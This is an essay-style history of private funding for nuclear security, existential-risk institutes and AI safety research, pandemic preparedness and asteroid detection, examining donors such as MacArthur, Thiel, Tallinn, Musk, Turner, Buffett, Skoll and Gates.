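### How much money the field lost

In 2022, Alexandra Toma, who directed the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations, tried to estimate how much funding MacArthur's withdrawal would remove. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs promise to donate part of what they make from selling their companies, had proposed the study. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear work, including about $15 million from MacArthur. Longview Philanthropy,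 which advises wealthy donors and has close ties to effective altruism, expected to begin giving about $10 million a year. Toma therefore forecast a gap of about $5 million a year once MacArthur's capstone money ran out after 2023.

MacArthur's officials usually spoke of $20 million a year rather than $15 million, a difference that probably depends on the years counted. The $100.8 million averages about $20 million a year over five years, and a little over $14 million over the seven calendar years from 2014 to 2020, the period Toma used.

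The total is harder to pin down. Toma took hers from the Funders Group's data, which it publishes with the research organisation Candid as the Peace and Security Funding Map. The Map's annual totals for nuclear issues appear in a forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues in 2025?*

| Year | Nuclear grants in the Map |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
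| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

Taken literally, these figures mean funding fell by two-thirds in three years. MacArthur's withdrawal can't have caused that, because the $56.5 million drop is about three times what the foundation gave in a year, and it was still making grants in 2021.

Much of the swing probably comes from how the Map classifies and dates grants. *Carnegie Corporation of New York Among Nuclear Security Funders* (Longley, 2020) reported that the Funders Group's own index recorded $37 million in nuclear grants for 2018, less than half the Map's figure for that year. The Map's nuclear category includes medical research that uses the word "nuclear" in a different sense, and grants to the Nuclear Threat Initiative for work on biological threats. Grant databases also often record a multi-year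 award entirely in the year a foundation approves it, so a few big awards can distort a year's total. The latest years tend to look low until foundations have filed all their reports, and the forecasting question seems to date from 2022, when the 2021 figure was still new.

The lower totals look like a more realistic measure of nuclear policy funding. The Carnegie Corporation of New York planned about $8 million in nuclear grants for 2020, which together with MacArthur's usual $15 million to $20 million makes up most of the Map's $33.5 million. GiveWell's *Nuclear weapons policy* gave an earlier estimate of about $30 million a year from the major American foundations. If the true total was in the low $30 millions, MacArthur had been supplying nearly half of it, rather than the third that Toma's figures imply. Rohlfing said that MacArthur itself estimated its share at about 45%.

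Toma's forecast also depended on Longview finding its $10 million a year, which soon became less likely. The FTX Future Fund, a foundation financed by the owners of a cryptocurrency exchange, had been expected to put about that much into nuclear work, but it closed when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Founders Pledge's later guide for donors, *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, puts the total after MacArthur's exit at about $30 million a year. That is $17 million less than Toma's total of $47 million, rather than $5 million less. But subtracting MacArthur's $15 million from her total gives nearly the same figure, so the guide may not contain any new evidence. The grants that newer funders have announced are better evidence.

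Toma herself thought the totals were misleading, because MacArthur had supported several organisations with few other major funders. Tierney said his centre could adjust because its finances were stable. An institute that had relied on MacArthur for most of its budget could close even if the field's total funding barely changed.

### Earlier exits

Nuclear experts had lost funders before. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a former MacArthur vice-president's count of foundations making grants in international security, which fell from 75 in 1984 to 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. Some donors thought arms control had stalled, and many analysts doubted that private money had done much to end the Cold War. The W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations were among those that withdrew in the following decade. Jones later dissolved, so neither a better strategy nor an internal champion could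 have kept it in the field.

The Hewlett Foundation's departure was more like MacArthur's. Hewlett ran a Nuclear Security Initiative and commissioned an evaluation of it. It had moved on to cybersecurity by 2015, when Inside Philanthropy's *Can Nukes Get Any Scarier?* named it, MacArthur and Carnegie as the three big nuclear funders of recent years. According to Longley, Hewlett was still among the top three funders of peace and security in 2018, so a table of that wider category would not show that nuclear experts had lost Hewlett's support.

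Hewlett left just as MacArthur was starting the Big Bet, so grantees had somewhere else to apply. When MacArthur left, Carnegie was the largest remaining foundation funder, and it was giving roughly half as much as MacArthur had.

### The replacement funders

Longview hired Carl Robichaud, who had run Carnegie's nuclear grants, and Matthew Gentzel, a former Defense Department analyst, to lead its nuclear programme. The field is so small that the lead nuclear officers of its two biggest foundations both moved to other nuclear funders within about two years. Longview now runs a Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, and Founders Pledge makes nuclear grants from a fund for global catastrophic risks.

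Founders Pledge wants donors to do more than restore the work MacArthur funded. In its guide, it argues that the harm from nuclear war rises faster than the size of the war, since a full exchange between great powers could cause a nuclear winter, while a limited one probably would not. Donors should therefore focus more on what happens after the first weapon goes off, including hotlines and ways to stop escalation or end a war. Other funders have neglected this work, possibly for ideological reasons, so an extra dollar should achieve more there.

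One difficulty is that every large nuclear war begins with a first use, so preventing first use also prevents the large war. Founders Pledge can reply that prevention already gets most of the money, but that reply has been weaker since MacArthur withdrew, and it weakens further with every prevention programme that closes.

In April 2025 Carnegie brought several of these funders together in a consortium to give up to $10.2 million over two years. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) says Carnegie promised up to $4 million of this. Longview, Founders Pledge, the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor were to supply the rest. These four would together give about $3 million a year, a fifth of what Toma estimates MacArthur used to give, and they might have spent some of that on nuclear work anyway.

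According to Persbo and Seyle, who both work for PAX sapiens, Carnegie collects the consortium's applications and passes them to the members, and each member decides for itself which ones to support. They expect this to attract donors who want to keep control of their money while sharing the work of reviewing proposals. Applicants can reach several funders with one form, and one member can still fund a project that another has rejected.

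The first round drew nearly 500 applications and funded 12, for a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). The individual grants in Carnegie's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) suggest that Carnegie paid about $3 million of that and the other members about $2.5 million. Longview helped to fund 10 of the 12 projects. Founders Pledge is named as a supporter of only one, a $440,000 project on crisis communications to which Carnegie gave $400,000.

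The first round of pooled grants does not support the claim in Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* that pooling allows larger grants than any single funder could offer. The largest grant was $680,000, and in the same month Carnegie alone gave Princeton University $800,000. Only three of the twelve pooled grants reached $500,000, which Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* had reported at the launch as the likely minimum.

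These awards fund different work from MacArthur's grants. The winners will run war games on limited nuclear strikes, study how to verify that no country has put warheads in orbit, and estimate how much weapons material China has. The awards are also restricted, while the largest part of MacArthur's capstone funding was general support. An institute that lost MacArthur's money can therefore win one and still struggle to pay its permanent staff.

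Longview also makes grants outside the consortium, so the newer funders give more than $2.5 million. But they would need to give several times that amount every year to reach the $10 million Toma assumed in her forecast, so the $5 million gap she predicted now looks too optimistic.

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks* describes the consortium's second round, which the Swedish foundation joined as a new member. Applications for grants of $50,000 to $1 million closed on 29 May 2026, with decisions expected in late autumn or winter. Meanwhile, Ploughshares, which Belcher still led when MacArthur's programme closed, had tried to fill part of the gap with flexible grants and support services. It still depends on donations, and it asked the public for year-end gifts in *Forty-five years of building a safer world*, a page from November 2026.

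Carnegie is now the largest private funder of nuclear security. In the October before its January awards, it announced $3.2 million in grants to seven organisations for work on new technologies (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2025). The two rounds total $11.4 million, still less than MacArthur's average during the Big Bet.

In June 2026 Carnegie renamed itself the Andrew Carnegie Foundation (Ford 2026, *Carnegie Corporation of New York Changes Its Name*). That year it appointed Jonathan Tepperman, a foreign-policy editor, to run its international programme, which has more than $70 million a year to spend (The NonProfit Times, *Tepperman New VP At Carnegie Corporation*). The foundation has announced no plan to reduce its nuclear grants, but they make up only a small part of Tepperman's budget. If he spent the money elsewhere, no private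 funder of comparable size would remain.

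## Individual patrons of the first existential-risk institutes, 2000 to 2015

The institutes that first studied existential risk as a whole relied early on individual donors, most of whom had made their money in computing. None of the big nuclear foundations appears among the institutes' main early donors. The individuals' gifts were modest by the standards of MacArthur or Carnegie, often a few hundred thousand dollars or less, but the institutes were so small that one gift could cover a whole payroll.

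### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute

In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist aged 20, founded the first of these organisations, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins. The institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, says its founders originally wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Over the next three years Yudkowsky came to think that such an AI would not necessarily follow human morality, and he turned to working out how to make one safe.

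It is unclear how much the Atkinses gave. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list of people who gave $5,000 or more and wanted recognition, doesn't include them. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the institute's tax filings, found that Yudkowsky lived on research grants from the institute between 2002 and 2005. Because he was also an officer, the filings specified that no public funds paid for those grants. The founders are the most likely source of the money.

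Tyler Emerson, who became executive director in 2004, moved the institute from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That December, the institute began an appeal in which Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched other people's donations up to $100,000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Donations reached that limit, and Thiel joined the board of advisers shortly before the appeal closed. In 2006 he helped start the institute's Singularity Summit, an annual conference about the prospect of superhuman AI and other new technologies.

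Other large donors followed. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. These three gifts made up most of the year's donations. The outsider who read the tax filings had expected many small donors and admitted being wrong.

The clearest record of the budget is a set of notes by GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, from a conversation with the institute's staff in February 2011. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year. Over the previous year it had raised between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel, so he supplied between 36% and 50% of its income. Its four full-time employees earned about $226,000 in total, less than Thiel gave. The institute had little to fall back on if he stopped giving, since its reserves would not have covered a year's costs. In 2009 it had also reported a theft of $118,803, nearly as much as Thiel's 2007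 gift.

The Thiel Foundation's gifts totalled $1,627,000 and ended in 2015. Several of the other large donors wrote software. MIRI credits Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar digital-currency systems, with $773,137, and Loren Merritt, who developed a video-compression library, with $750,000. Those totals are undated, include matching money and cover gifts up to April 2026, so they are only an upper limit on what either man gave before 2015. Some of the larger donors discovered the institute through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky published online in instalments from 2010.

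### James Martin and the Future of Humanity Institute

James Martin studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and made a fortune advising businesses and governments on computing. He thought university researchers had become too specialised, and in June 2005 he gave Oxford £60 million for an interdisciplinary school, according to Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005). Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, puts the gift at more than £70 million and calls it the largest the university had ever received.

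Nick Bostrom was a young philosopher at Oxford who had already met Martin. He heard about the planned gift from a colleague, Julian Savulescu, and made his case to the university's fundraisers. According to institute legend, Oxford then seated him next to Martin at a dinner for its biggest donors. Nobody remembers the details well, but a small part of the gift paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which opened in 2005 with enough money to support a few people for three years.

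Anders Sandberg, one of the first people Bostrom hired, wrote the institute's history after it closed. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, lists these sources for its first decade:

| Source | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
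| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £0.76 million |

The total is about £4.2 million, or less than £400,000 a year, and Martin's school supplied 60% of it. The list seems to leave out some public money, since the European Union paid for the institute's first major project.

To draw in other donors, Martin promised Oxford a further $50 million in 2009 if it could raise the same amount elsewhere. Within a year the university had persuaded 30 donors to give at least $1 million each (Newman 2010, *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it*). Martin was less demanding about what FHI studied, though he took a close interest in its research and promoted it on his visits to Oxford. His school asked FHI to look out for long-term problems while the school's other institutes worked on narrower ones, and its director expected researchers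 to explain how their findings could make a practical difference.

FHI's other funders did more to steer its research. The EU project, from 2006 to 2008, dealt with the ethics of enhancing human abilities, which became a major focus of the early years. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were creating a shared danger by all relying on the same catastrophe models. Sandberg thought that work useful but not a natural fit. He also quotes an online comment by someone at FHI, who complained that the lack of unrestricted donations forced staff to chase academic grants and do less relevant work to get them. FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, so one such project could take up much of the institute's time.

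### Jaan Tallinn's early gifts

After selling his Skype shares, Jaan Tallinn was looking for something to do in 2007 when he found one of Yudkowsky's essays online. He spent most of a year reading the rest, more than a thousand of them, and met Yudkowsky around 2009. Tallinn then gave the institute $5,000, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*. At the end of 2010 he and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match up to $125,000 in donations. By 2018 Tallinn had given the institute more than $600,000 and FHI more than $310,000, though some of that came after 2015.

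Tallinn explained his reasons in May 2011 to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, who was deciding whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations. In the edited record of their exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), the two agree that the subject is important but disagree about nearly everything else. Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster at more than 10%. He said these odds made him feel like someone with a terminal disease, for whom searching for a cure too early was better than doing nothing. He admitted that he knew little about the institute's research. He thought its greatest contribution was pointing out the problem, and he could vouch as a programmer that its staff were intelligent and understood what had to be solved.

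Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do useful safety research so far ahead, and compared it to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He also thought the institute had prepared for the wrong kind of machine. Its researchers worried about a program that would rewrite its own code and pursue goals in the world. Karnofsky thought engineers might instead build something like Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. Tallinn replied that somebody would soon connect such a program to another that acted on its answers. Karnofsky agreed that the machine would be very dangerous, but mainly because of what its owner might do with it. He thought research on giving machines safe goals would not help much with that. Dario Amodei, who later headed the AI company Anthropic, joined the call and thought the institute's concepts were so vague that they might not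 apply to whatever happened.

A year later Karnofsky published his reasons for not recommending the institute. He wanted technical credentials or a product that showed the team's ability, while Tallinn was satisfied with his own impression of the people. The institute had so little to show that it could hardly have passed an ordinary grant review, but it could raise money from a patron like Tallinn, who had spent a year considering its ideas.

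In 2012 Tallinn also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and gave close to $200,000. Tallinn and Price had shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen in 2011. Price recalls in CSER's *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as of heart disease or cancer. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's first executive director.

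CSER's researchers also study climate change, nuclear war and biological weapons. Tallinn told Popular Science that these subjects were "really just gateway drugs", and that people who came because they worried about the climate would learn to worry about AI and stay. He still paid for a centre with a broad remit. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American group that started in the same period, had a similarly broad remit but relied on small donors.

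### Who chose the subjects

These donors may have been the only people willing to pay for ideas that no institution would fund. Sandberg's account supports this view. He says academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record and an obvious home in some discipline, and FHI at first had none of these. GiveWell also refused, even though its staff took the argument seriously enough to spend weeks on it.

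But the description fits only superintelligent AI. Foundations had funded research on nuclear war since the 1950s, the EU paid for work on human enhancement, and two of the world's most conservative universities agreed to house the new institutes. Even for AI, the description was out of date by 2015. That year Open Philanthropy helped fund AI safety grants and thought it fairly likely that some of the recipients could have found money elsewhere.

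Tallinn's remark about gateway drugs is the best evidence for a less flattering reading, that rich technologists set the field's subjects to suit their own interests. But the order of events is evidence against the idea that donors told researchers what to study. Bostrom was writing about existential risk by 2001, four years before Martin's gift. Yudkowsky had begun to worry about dangerous AI before Thiel gave him any money. FHI moved towards AI after 2009, when one chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on existential risk outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI's main funder at the time was a school that also paid for research on many other global problems. The known conditions on gifts from Thiel, Tallinn and Martin mostly required other people to give as well.

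Donors can shape a field without instructing researchers, though, by choosing whom to pay. Tallinn became a patron because he had read Yudkowsky, and Martin because he had met Bostrom. People who write software for a living were more likely than most to read many essays about machine intelligence, or to find them convincing. Someone with an equally good case for studying supervolcanoes had no comparable audience of rich readers. The researchers chose their own subjects, but the donors' tastes strongly influenced which researchers could afford to hire anyone. This seems to explain AI's early prominence better than the donors' courage or self-interest does.

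### Elon Musk's $10 million

*Superintelligence* sold well, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and an adviser to CSER, was among those who praised it publicly. In January 2015 he attended a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer group founded the year before. Tallinn was one of FLI's founders, and the physicist Max Tegmark was its president. FLI also published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI safe, and leading researchers from Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google's DeepMind signed it. Musk cited those signatures as his reason for committing $10 million to such research, according to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*.

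FLI offered $6 million of this in an open competition. Applicants had until 1 March to send a proposal of 300 to 1,000 words, in fields ranging from computer science to law and ethics. Nearly 300 teams applied. AI experts reviewed the proposals, FLI asked the better applicants for a longer version, and a panel chose the winners in late June. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winning teams, which would share about $7 million over up to three years, an average of roughly $190,000 each.

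The extra million came from Open Philanthropy, then still part of GiveWell. Its staff had followed the competition closely, and Amodei, by then one of their technical advisers, had helped review the first round. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), they concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded, so they added $1,186,000. One of the winners was MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, whose work Karnofsky and Amodei had questioned four years earlier.

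Musk's money came with two awkward conditions. Universities could take no more than 15% for overheads, and some applicants weren't sure whether they should negotiate this with their employers. FLI also had to spend exactly $2 million in each of three years. Most applicants wanted the same amount every year, but some needed only one or two years of funding, and choosing any of those would have left money unspent in the third year. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such restriction, so it could pay for shorter projects, and its staff persuaded many other applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

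The organisers also told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants wondered whether so little money was worth the paperwork, and some strong teams from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why the winning projects included rather little work on deep learning, the technique behind the most advanced AI then and now.

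The competition brought established academics into a field that outsiders had started. The winners included Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers, and Manuela Veloso, a past president. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, led another project. AI Impacts, a small group that forecasts progress in AI, received $49,310, which paid for a part-time researcher for a year.

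The existing institutes also won substantial grants. The largest single award was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). This was almost certainly the £1 million that went to FHI and CSER for joint research on AI policy, since the two sums were about equal at that year's exchange rate. Sandberg reports that FHI's researchers won $1.8 million in all, about a quarter of the total. Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at FHI, had helped run the competition.

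Open Philanthropy's staff attended the panel's meeting and thought it had judged the proposals on quality, without favouring either mainstream academics or people already in AI safety. But Open Philanthropy disclosed that one staff member who worked on the grant had been employed at FHI and was a friend of Dewey's, and that MIRI's former director had become a GiveWell analyst. These ties make Open Philanthropy's good opinion of the process less reassuring, though so few people worked on the subject in 2015 that an expert panel without such ties would have been hard to assemble.

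Musk's pledge would have covered the Singularity Institute's 2010 spending for twenty years. It was six times what the Thiel Foundation gave that institute in a decade, and more than the £4.2 million in Sandberg's list of FHI's income. FLI kept the remaining $4 million for whichever lines of research turned out best. The whole pledge was for work on AI, so people who studied pandemics or nuclear war at the same institutes gained little from the largest gift their field had yet received.

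## Funders of nuclear, biological and natural threats outside effective altruism

Some of the largest private gifts for preventing global catastrophes came from people who never used the term "existential risk" and had no connection with effective altruism. They worried about a stolen nuclear bomb, another Ebola outbreak or an asteroid hitting a city. Most of them assumed that governments would have to do the bulk of the work and designed their gifts accordingly.

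### Ted Turner's shares

In 2000 Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, saw a television report on the thousands of nuclear weapons still deployed a decade after the Cold War. He phoned Sam Nunn, the former senator behind the Nunn–Lugar programme, and Charles Curtis, a former deputy energy secretary. NTI's *The Legacy of Ted Turner* describes Turner as an idealist who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and Nunn as a pragmatist who thought about what governments could realistically do. The two men agreed to leave abolition aside and work on steps they both supported.

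Nunn and Curtis began a feasibility study that July, and they and Turner went to Harvard as part of it, according to Belfer Center's *Turner and Nunn Take on Nuclear Threat*. They launched the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) on 8 January 2001 with $250 million to spend over five years, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Launched* (2001). Turner alone would have been giving $50 million a year, more than Toma's later estimate for all private nuclear funders combined.

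Turner had pledged the money in shares of AOL Time Warner, the media company that owned CNN. By October 2002 the shares had lost nearly 80% of their value, according to AccessWDUN's *Billionaire Warren Buffett gives money, advice to Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2002). His whole holding had shrunk from nearly $7.5 billion to about $1.6 billion in a year, and he said he would spread his gifts over several more years (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Belt-Tightening at Two Foundations Puts the Squeeze on Charities* (2002)). NTI had spent about $37 million by then, or roughly $21 million a year, less than half the annual amount Turner had promised.

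Other foundations that relied on a single company had the same trouble. The Packard Foundation held mostly Hewlett-Packard stock, and its endowment fell from about $13 billion in 1999 to less than $4 billion. The Gates Foundation, which had largely protected its endowment from the stock market, was still increasing some of its grants. NTI was less able to protect itself because it was waiting for one donor to give it his shares.

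The investor Warren Buffett then pledged $2.5 million, which was only about two and a half weeks of the budget Turner had originally promised. NTI badly needed more donors. Nunn admitted that until then it had "basically been using Ted's money", and he hoped Buffett's name would attract others.

### Buffett's $50 million and the matching condition

Nuclear power stations mostly run on uranium enriched to a few per cent. An enrichment plant that can do this can also enrich uranium far enough for a bomb. Countries that import their fuel sometimes say they need their own enrichment plant in case suppliers cut them off for political reasons. Nunn wanted to remove that reason, or excuse, by creating an emergency stock of fuel controlled by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog.

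In March 2005 he phoned Buffett from Vienna to ask for the money. Buffett agreed, provided the rest of the world put in two dollars for each of his, according to BuzzFeed News' *The World’s First Uranium Bank Is Getting Ready For Withdrawals*. Nunn announced the offer in September 2006. NTI would contribute $50 million, with Buffett's backing, if within two years the IAEA approved the reserve and one or more of its member states added $100 million in cash or uranium. The IAEA and its members would decide everything else, including where to keep the fuel and who could have it. Buffett wouldn't pay for the whole reserve because he considered creating it "inherently a governmental responsibility".

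An all-or-nothing match of this kind costs the donor nothing if governments don't respond. The contribution that completes the $100 million is also especially valuable, because it releases the whole $50 million. Horner and Meier's *Talks on Fuel Bank Stalled at IAEA* lists the pledges made by June 2009: $49.5 million from the United States, up to €25 million from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and $5 million from Norway. They totaled a little over $100 million.

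Raising the money was easier than getting the IAEA's board to approve the plan. Many developing countries suspected that rich suppliers wanted them to give up enrichment, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows for peaceful purposes. They had some reason to think so, because President George W. Bush had proposed a similar scheme in 2004 in which countries would renounce enrichment in return for fuel. Supporters of NTI's plan insisted that no country would lose any rights, but all the proposals so far had come from countries that sold fuel or might do so.

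NTI extended its deadline three times, by a year each time. The extensions made the deadline less of a threat, but supporters of the bank still found it useful. In September 2010 the American energy secretary, Steven Chu, warned that the $150 million would be at risk without a decision soon, according to Horner's *Countries Aim for Fuel Bank Endorsement*. The board approved the bank on 3 December 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* (2010).

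Nunn said afterwards that a private organisation with flexible money can sometimes be a catalyst for governments, and that this was one of those times (NTI's *A “Breakthrough” in Global Cooperation to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*). He has a good case, because governments had talked about such a reserve for decades without creating one. But Russia paid for a similar reserve of its own at Angarsk in Siberia, which the board endorsed a year earlier, so some kind of fuel reserve would have existed without Buffett. The IAEA probably wouldn't have owned one without his money, though, and IAEA ownership matters to a country that doesn't want to depend on Moscow.

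### What the fuel bank produced

The IAEA took almost three and a half years to negotiate an agreement with Kazakhstan, which had offered to host the bank. They signed it in August 2015. Rauf (2015) blames the IAEA's demands and inexperience on both sides. He expected the uranium and its containers to cost at least $130 million and complained that the donors, including NTI, had not insisted on seeing detailed spending plans. Buffett's conditional gift gave him a strong say in whether the project went ahead, but neither he nor NTI seems to have used that influence to control how the IAEA ran it.

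The uranium arrived in October and December 2019, thirteen years after the pledge. Jawerth reports in *Fully Stocked and Operational* that the bank holds 90 tonnes, enough for one full load of a typical large reactor or three partial refuellings. Rauf says the commercial market supplies more than 380 refuellings a year. The original $150 million was meant to cover the bank's costs until 2036. A country can draw on the bank only if its supply has failed, it cannot buy fuel elsewhere, it complies with IAEA inspections, and it pays to replace what it takes.

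No country had asked for any of the fuel when The Astana Times published *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The bank is a reserve for emergencies, so the lack of requests doesn't mean it has failed. It is harder to tell whether any country has decided against building an enrichment plant because of the bank, since governments seldom explain why they didn't build something. One of NTI's board members had cited Iran's stated fear of losing foreign supplies in support of the plan, but the bank certainly didn't deter Iran, which went on to accumulate about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

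The bank may yet help with Iran, though nobody planned it for that. In May 2026 the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said Kazakhstan was willing to take Iran's uranium stockpile if Iran and the United States reached a deal (Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT*, 2026). He mentioned the bank as a reason the IAEA had somewhere to put the uranium (AKIpress' *Kazakhstan offers to take Iran’s uranium stockpile, watchdog says*).

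### Sloan and Skoll on epidemics

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation started a biosecurity programme in 2000, before the anthrax letters of 2001 made bioterrorism a national concern. The biochemist Paula Olsiewski ran it. The foundation spent about $44 million over roughly a decade, a large sum in a field with hardly any other private funders. It supported the Johns Hopkins centre that became one of the main American biosecurity institutes.

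Sloan also paid for work on the risk that legitimate research could help someone make a weapon, which biologists were only starting to discuss. Sloan and NTI funded a 2004 National Academies report that proposed a national board to advise on such research, and the government created one the same year. Sloan then funded a 2007 study of how companies that sell made-to-order DNA could check their customers and orders. These projects were cheap and had a clear audience, like the Harvard study that preceded the Nunn–Lugar act.

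By the time Sloan ended the programme, the US government was spending billions of dollars a year on biodefence, so a foundation could reasonably conclude that it had done its job. But most of the government money went to vaccines, drugs and detectors. Institutes that wanted to criticise official policy or study less popular dangers still needed private support, and few foundations offered it until Open Philanthropy entered the field several years later.

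Jeff Skoll, the first president of eBay, covered more threats. In 2009 he committed $100 million to what became the Skoll Global Threats Fund and hired Larry Brilliant, an epidemiologist who had worked on eradicating smallpox, to run it. The fund chose climate change, water shortages, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and conflict in the Middle East. Skoll wanted to prevent crises that could spread across borders and make one another worse, so the fund included water shortages and conflict in the Middle East, which would probably not count as extinction risks.

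The pandemic team concentrated on finding outbreaks sooner. Its Flu Near You project asked volunteers to report their symptoms online each week so that researchers could spot an outbreak before patients saw a doctor. Skoll's film company also made *Contagion* (2011), with Brilliant as an adviser. The film probably reached more people than any other work described in this section.

Skoll closed the fund at the end of 2017, after eight years. Its pandemic team became an independent organisation, Ending Pandemics, and some of its climate work also became independent. This was less abrupt than a sudden withdrawal, but the new organisations still had to find other donors. Covid-19 emerged two years later, and in 2020 Skoll gave another $100 million, mostly for pandemic response. His fund had tried to detect pandemics early.

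### A private asteroid telescope

The B612 Foundation's donors tried to replace a government rather than involve one. The former astronauts Ed Lu and Rusty Schweickart started the foundation in 2002 with two scientists, Piet Hut and Clark Chapman, to work on deflecting asteroids. They came to think that finding asteroids was more urgent than deflecting them. Astronomers had already located most of those over a kilometre wide, which could cause a global disaster, but only a small fraction of the smaller ones that could still destroy a city.

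In 2012 B612 announced Sentinel, an infrared telescope that would orbit the Sun near Venus and look outwards to see asteroids that the Sun's glare hides from observers on Earth. It would cost about $450 million. Lu pointed out that donors routinely pay that much for museums and concert halls. NASA agreed to help with communications and data, but B612 had to raise the money for the spacecraft.

Over the next two years, B612 raised between $1 million and $2 million a year in donations, mostly from individuals, many of them in the technology industry. At that rate, paying for the Sentinel telescope would have taken more than two centuries. NASA ended its agreement with B612 in 2015 because the foundation had missed its deadlines, and by 2017 B612 had given up on Sentinel.

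Lu's comparison with museums left out that museum donors can put their name on a building that opens within a few years. They can also pay for a single room, whereas a telescope is useless unless it is fully funded. B612 also had no equivalent of Buffett, a patron willing to promise a third of the cost if others supplied the rest. The government eventually funded a similar instrument. In 2022 NASA committed to launching an infrared telescope called NEO Surveyor by mid-2028, at a cost of about $1.2 billion, so B612's estimate may also have been too low.

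B612 still operates, but on a much smaller scale. Its researchers now write software that finds asteroids in existing telescope images, and in 2022 they announced the first 104. Small donors can pay for this work because each extra grant produces some extra results.

### Gates, Wellcome and CEPI

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. Scientists had developed promising vaccines years earlier, but companies had little reason to test them because Ebola was rare and struck poor countries. In 2015 three vaccine experts, including Jeremy Farrar, head of the British medical charity Wellcome, proposed a $2 billion global fund to get such vaccines ready in advance.

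The result was the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which Norway, India, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the World Economic Forum founded. It opened in January 2017 with $460 million. Gates and Wellcome each promised $100 million over five years, and Germany, Japan and Norway supplied most of the rest. Private donors provided about 43% of the initial funding, a larger share than the third of the fuel bank's funding that came from Buffett. They attached no all-or-nothing condition, so CEPI could begin work within months.

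CEPI started by funding vaccines for known diseases such as Lassa fever and Nipah. In January 2020, it was funding Covid-19 vaccine projects within two weeks of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. It later put several hundred million dollars into the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine. Governments, especially the American government, spent far more than CEPI on Covid vaccines, and some of the vaccines would have arrived without it. CEPI's clearest advantage was having staff and contracts already in place when the epidemic began.

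Governments were reluctant to fund CEPI, which exists to prevent pandemics, even though voters had just lived through one. CEPI asked for $3.5 billion for its next five years and had raised just over $1.5 billion by the end of its main pledging conference in March 2022, including $150 million each from Gates and Wellcome.

### How their choices differed from effective altruists'

Effective altruists try to compare causes before choosing one. Turner chose his after seeing a report on *60 Minutes*, and B612's founders knew about space from working in it or studying it. Effective altruism's individual patrons differ less from these funders than its professional staff do. Tallinn, for example, took up AI safety after finding an essay online.

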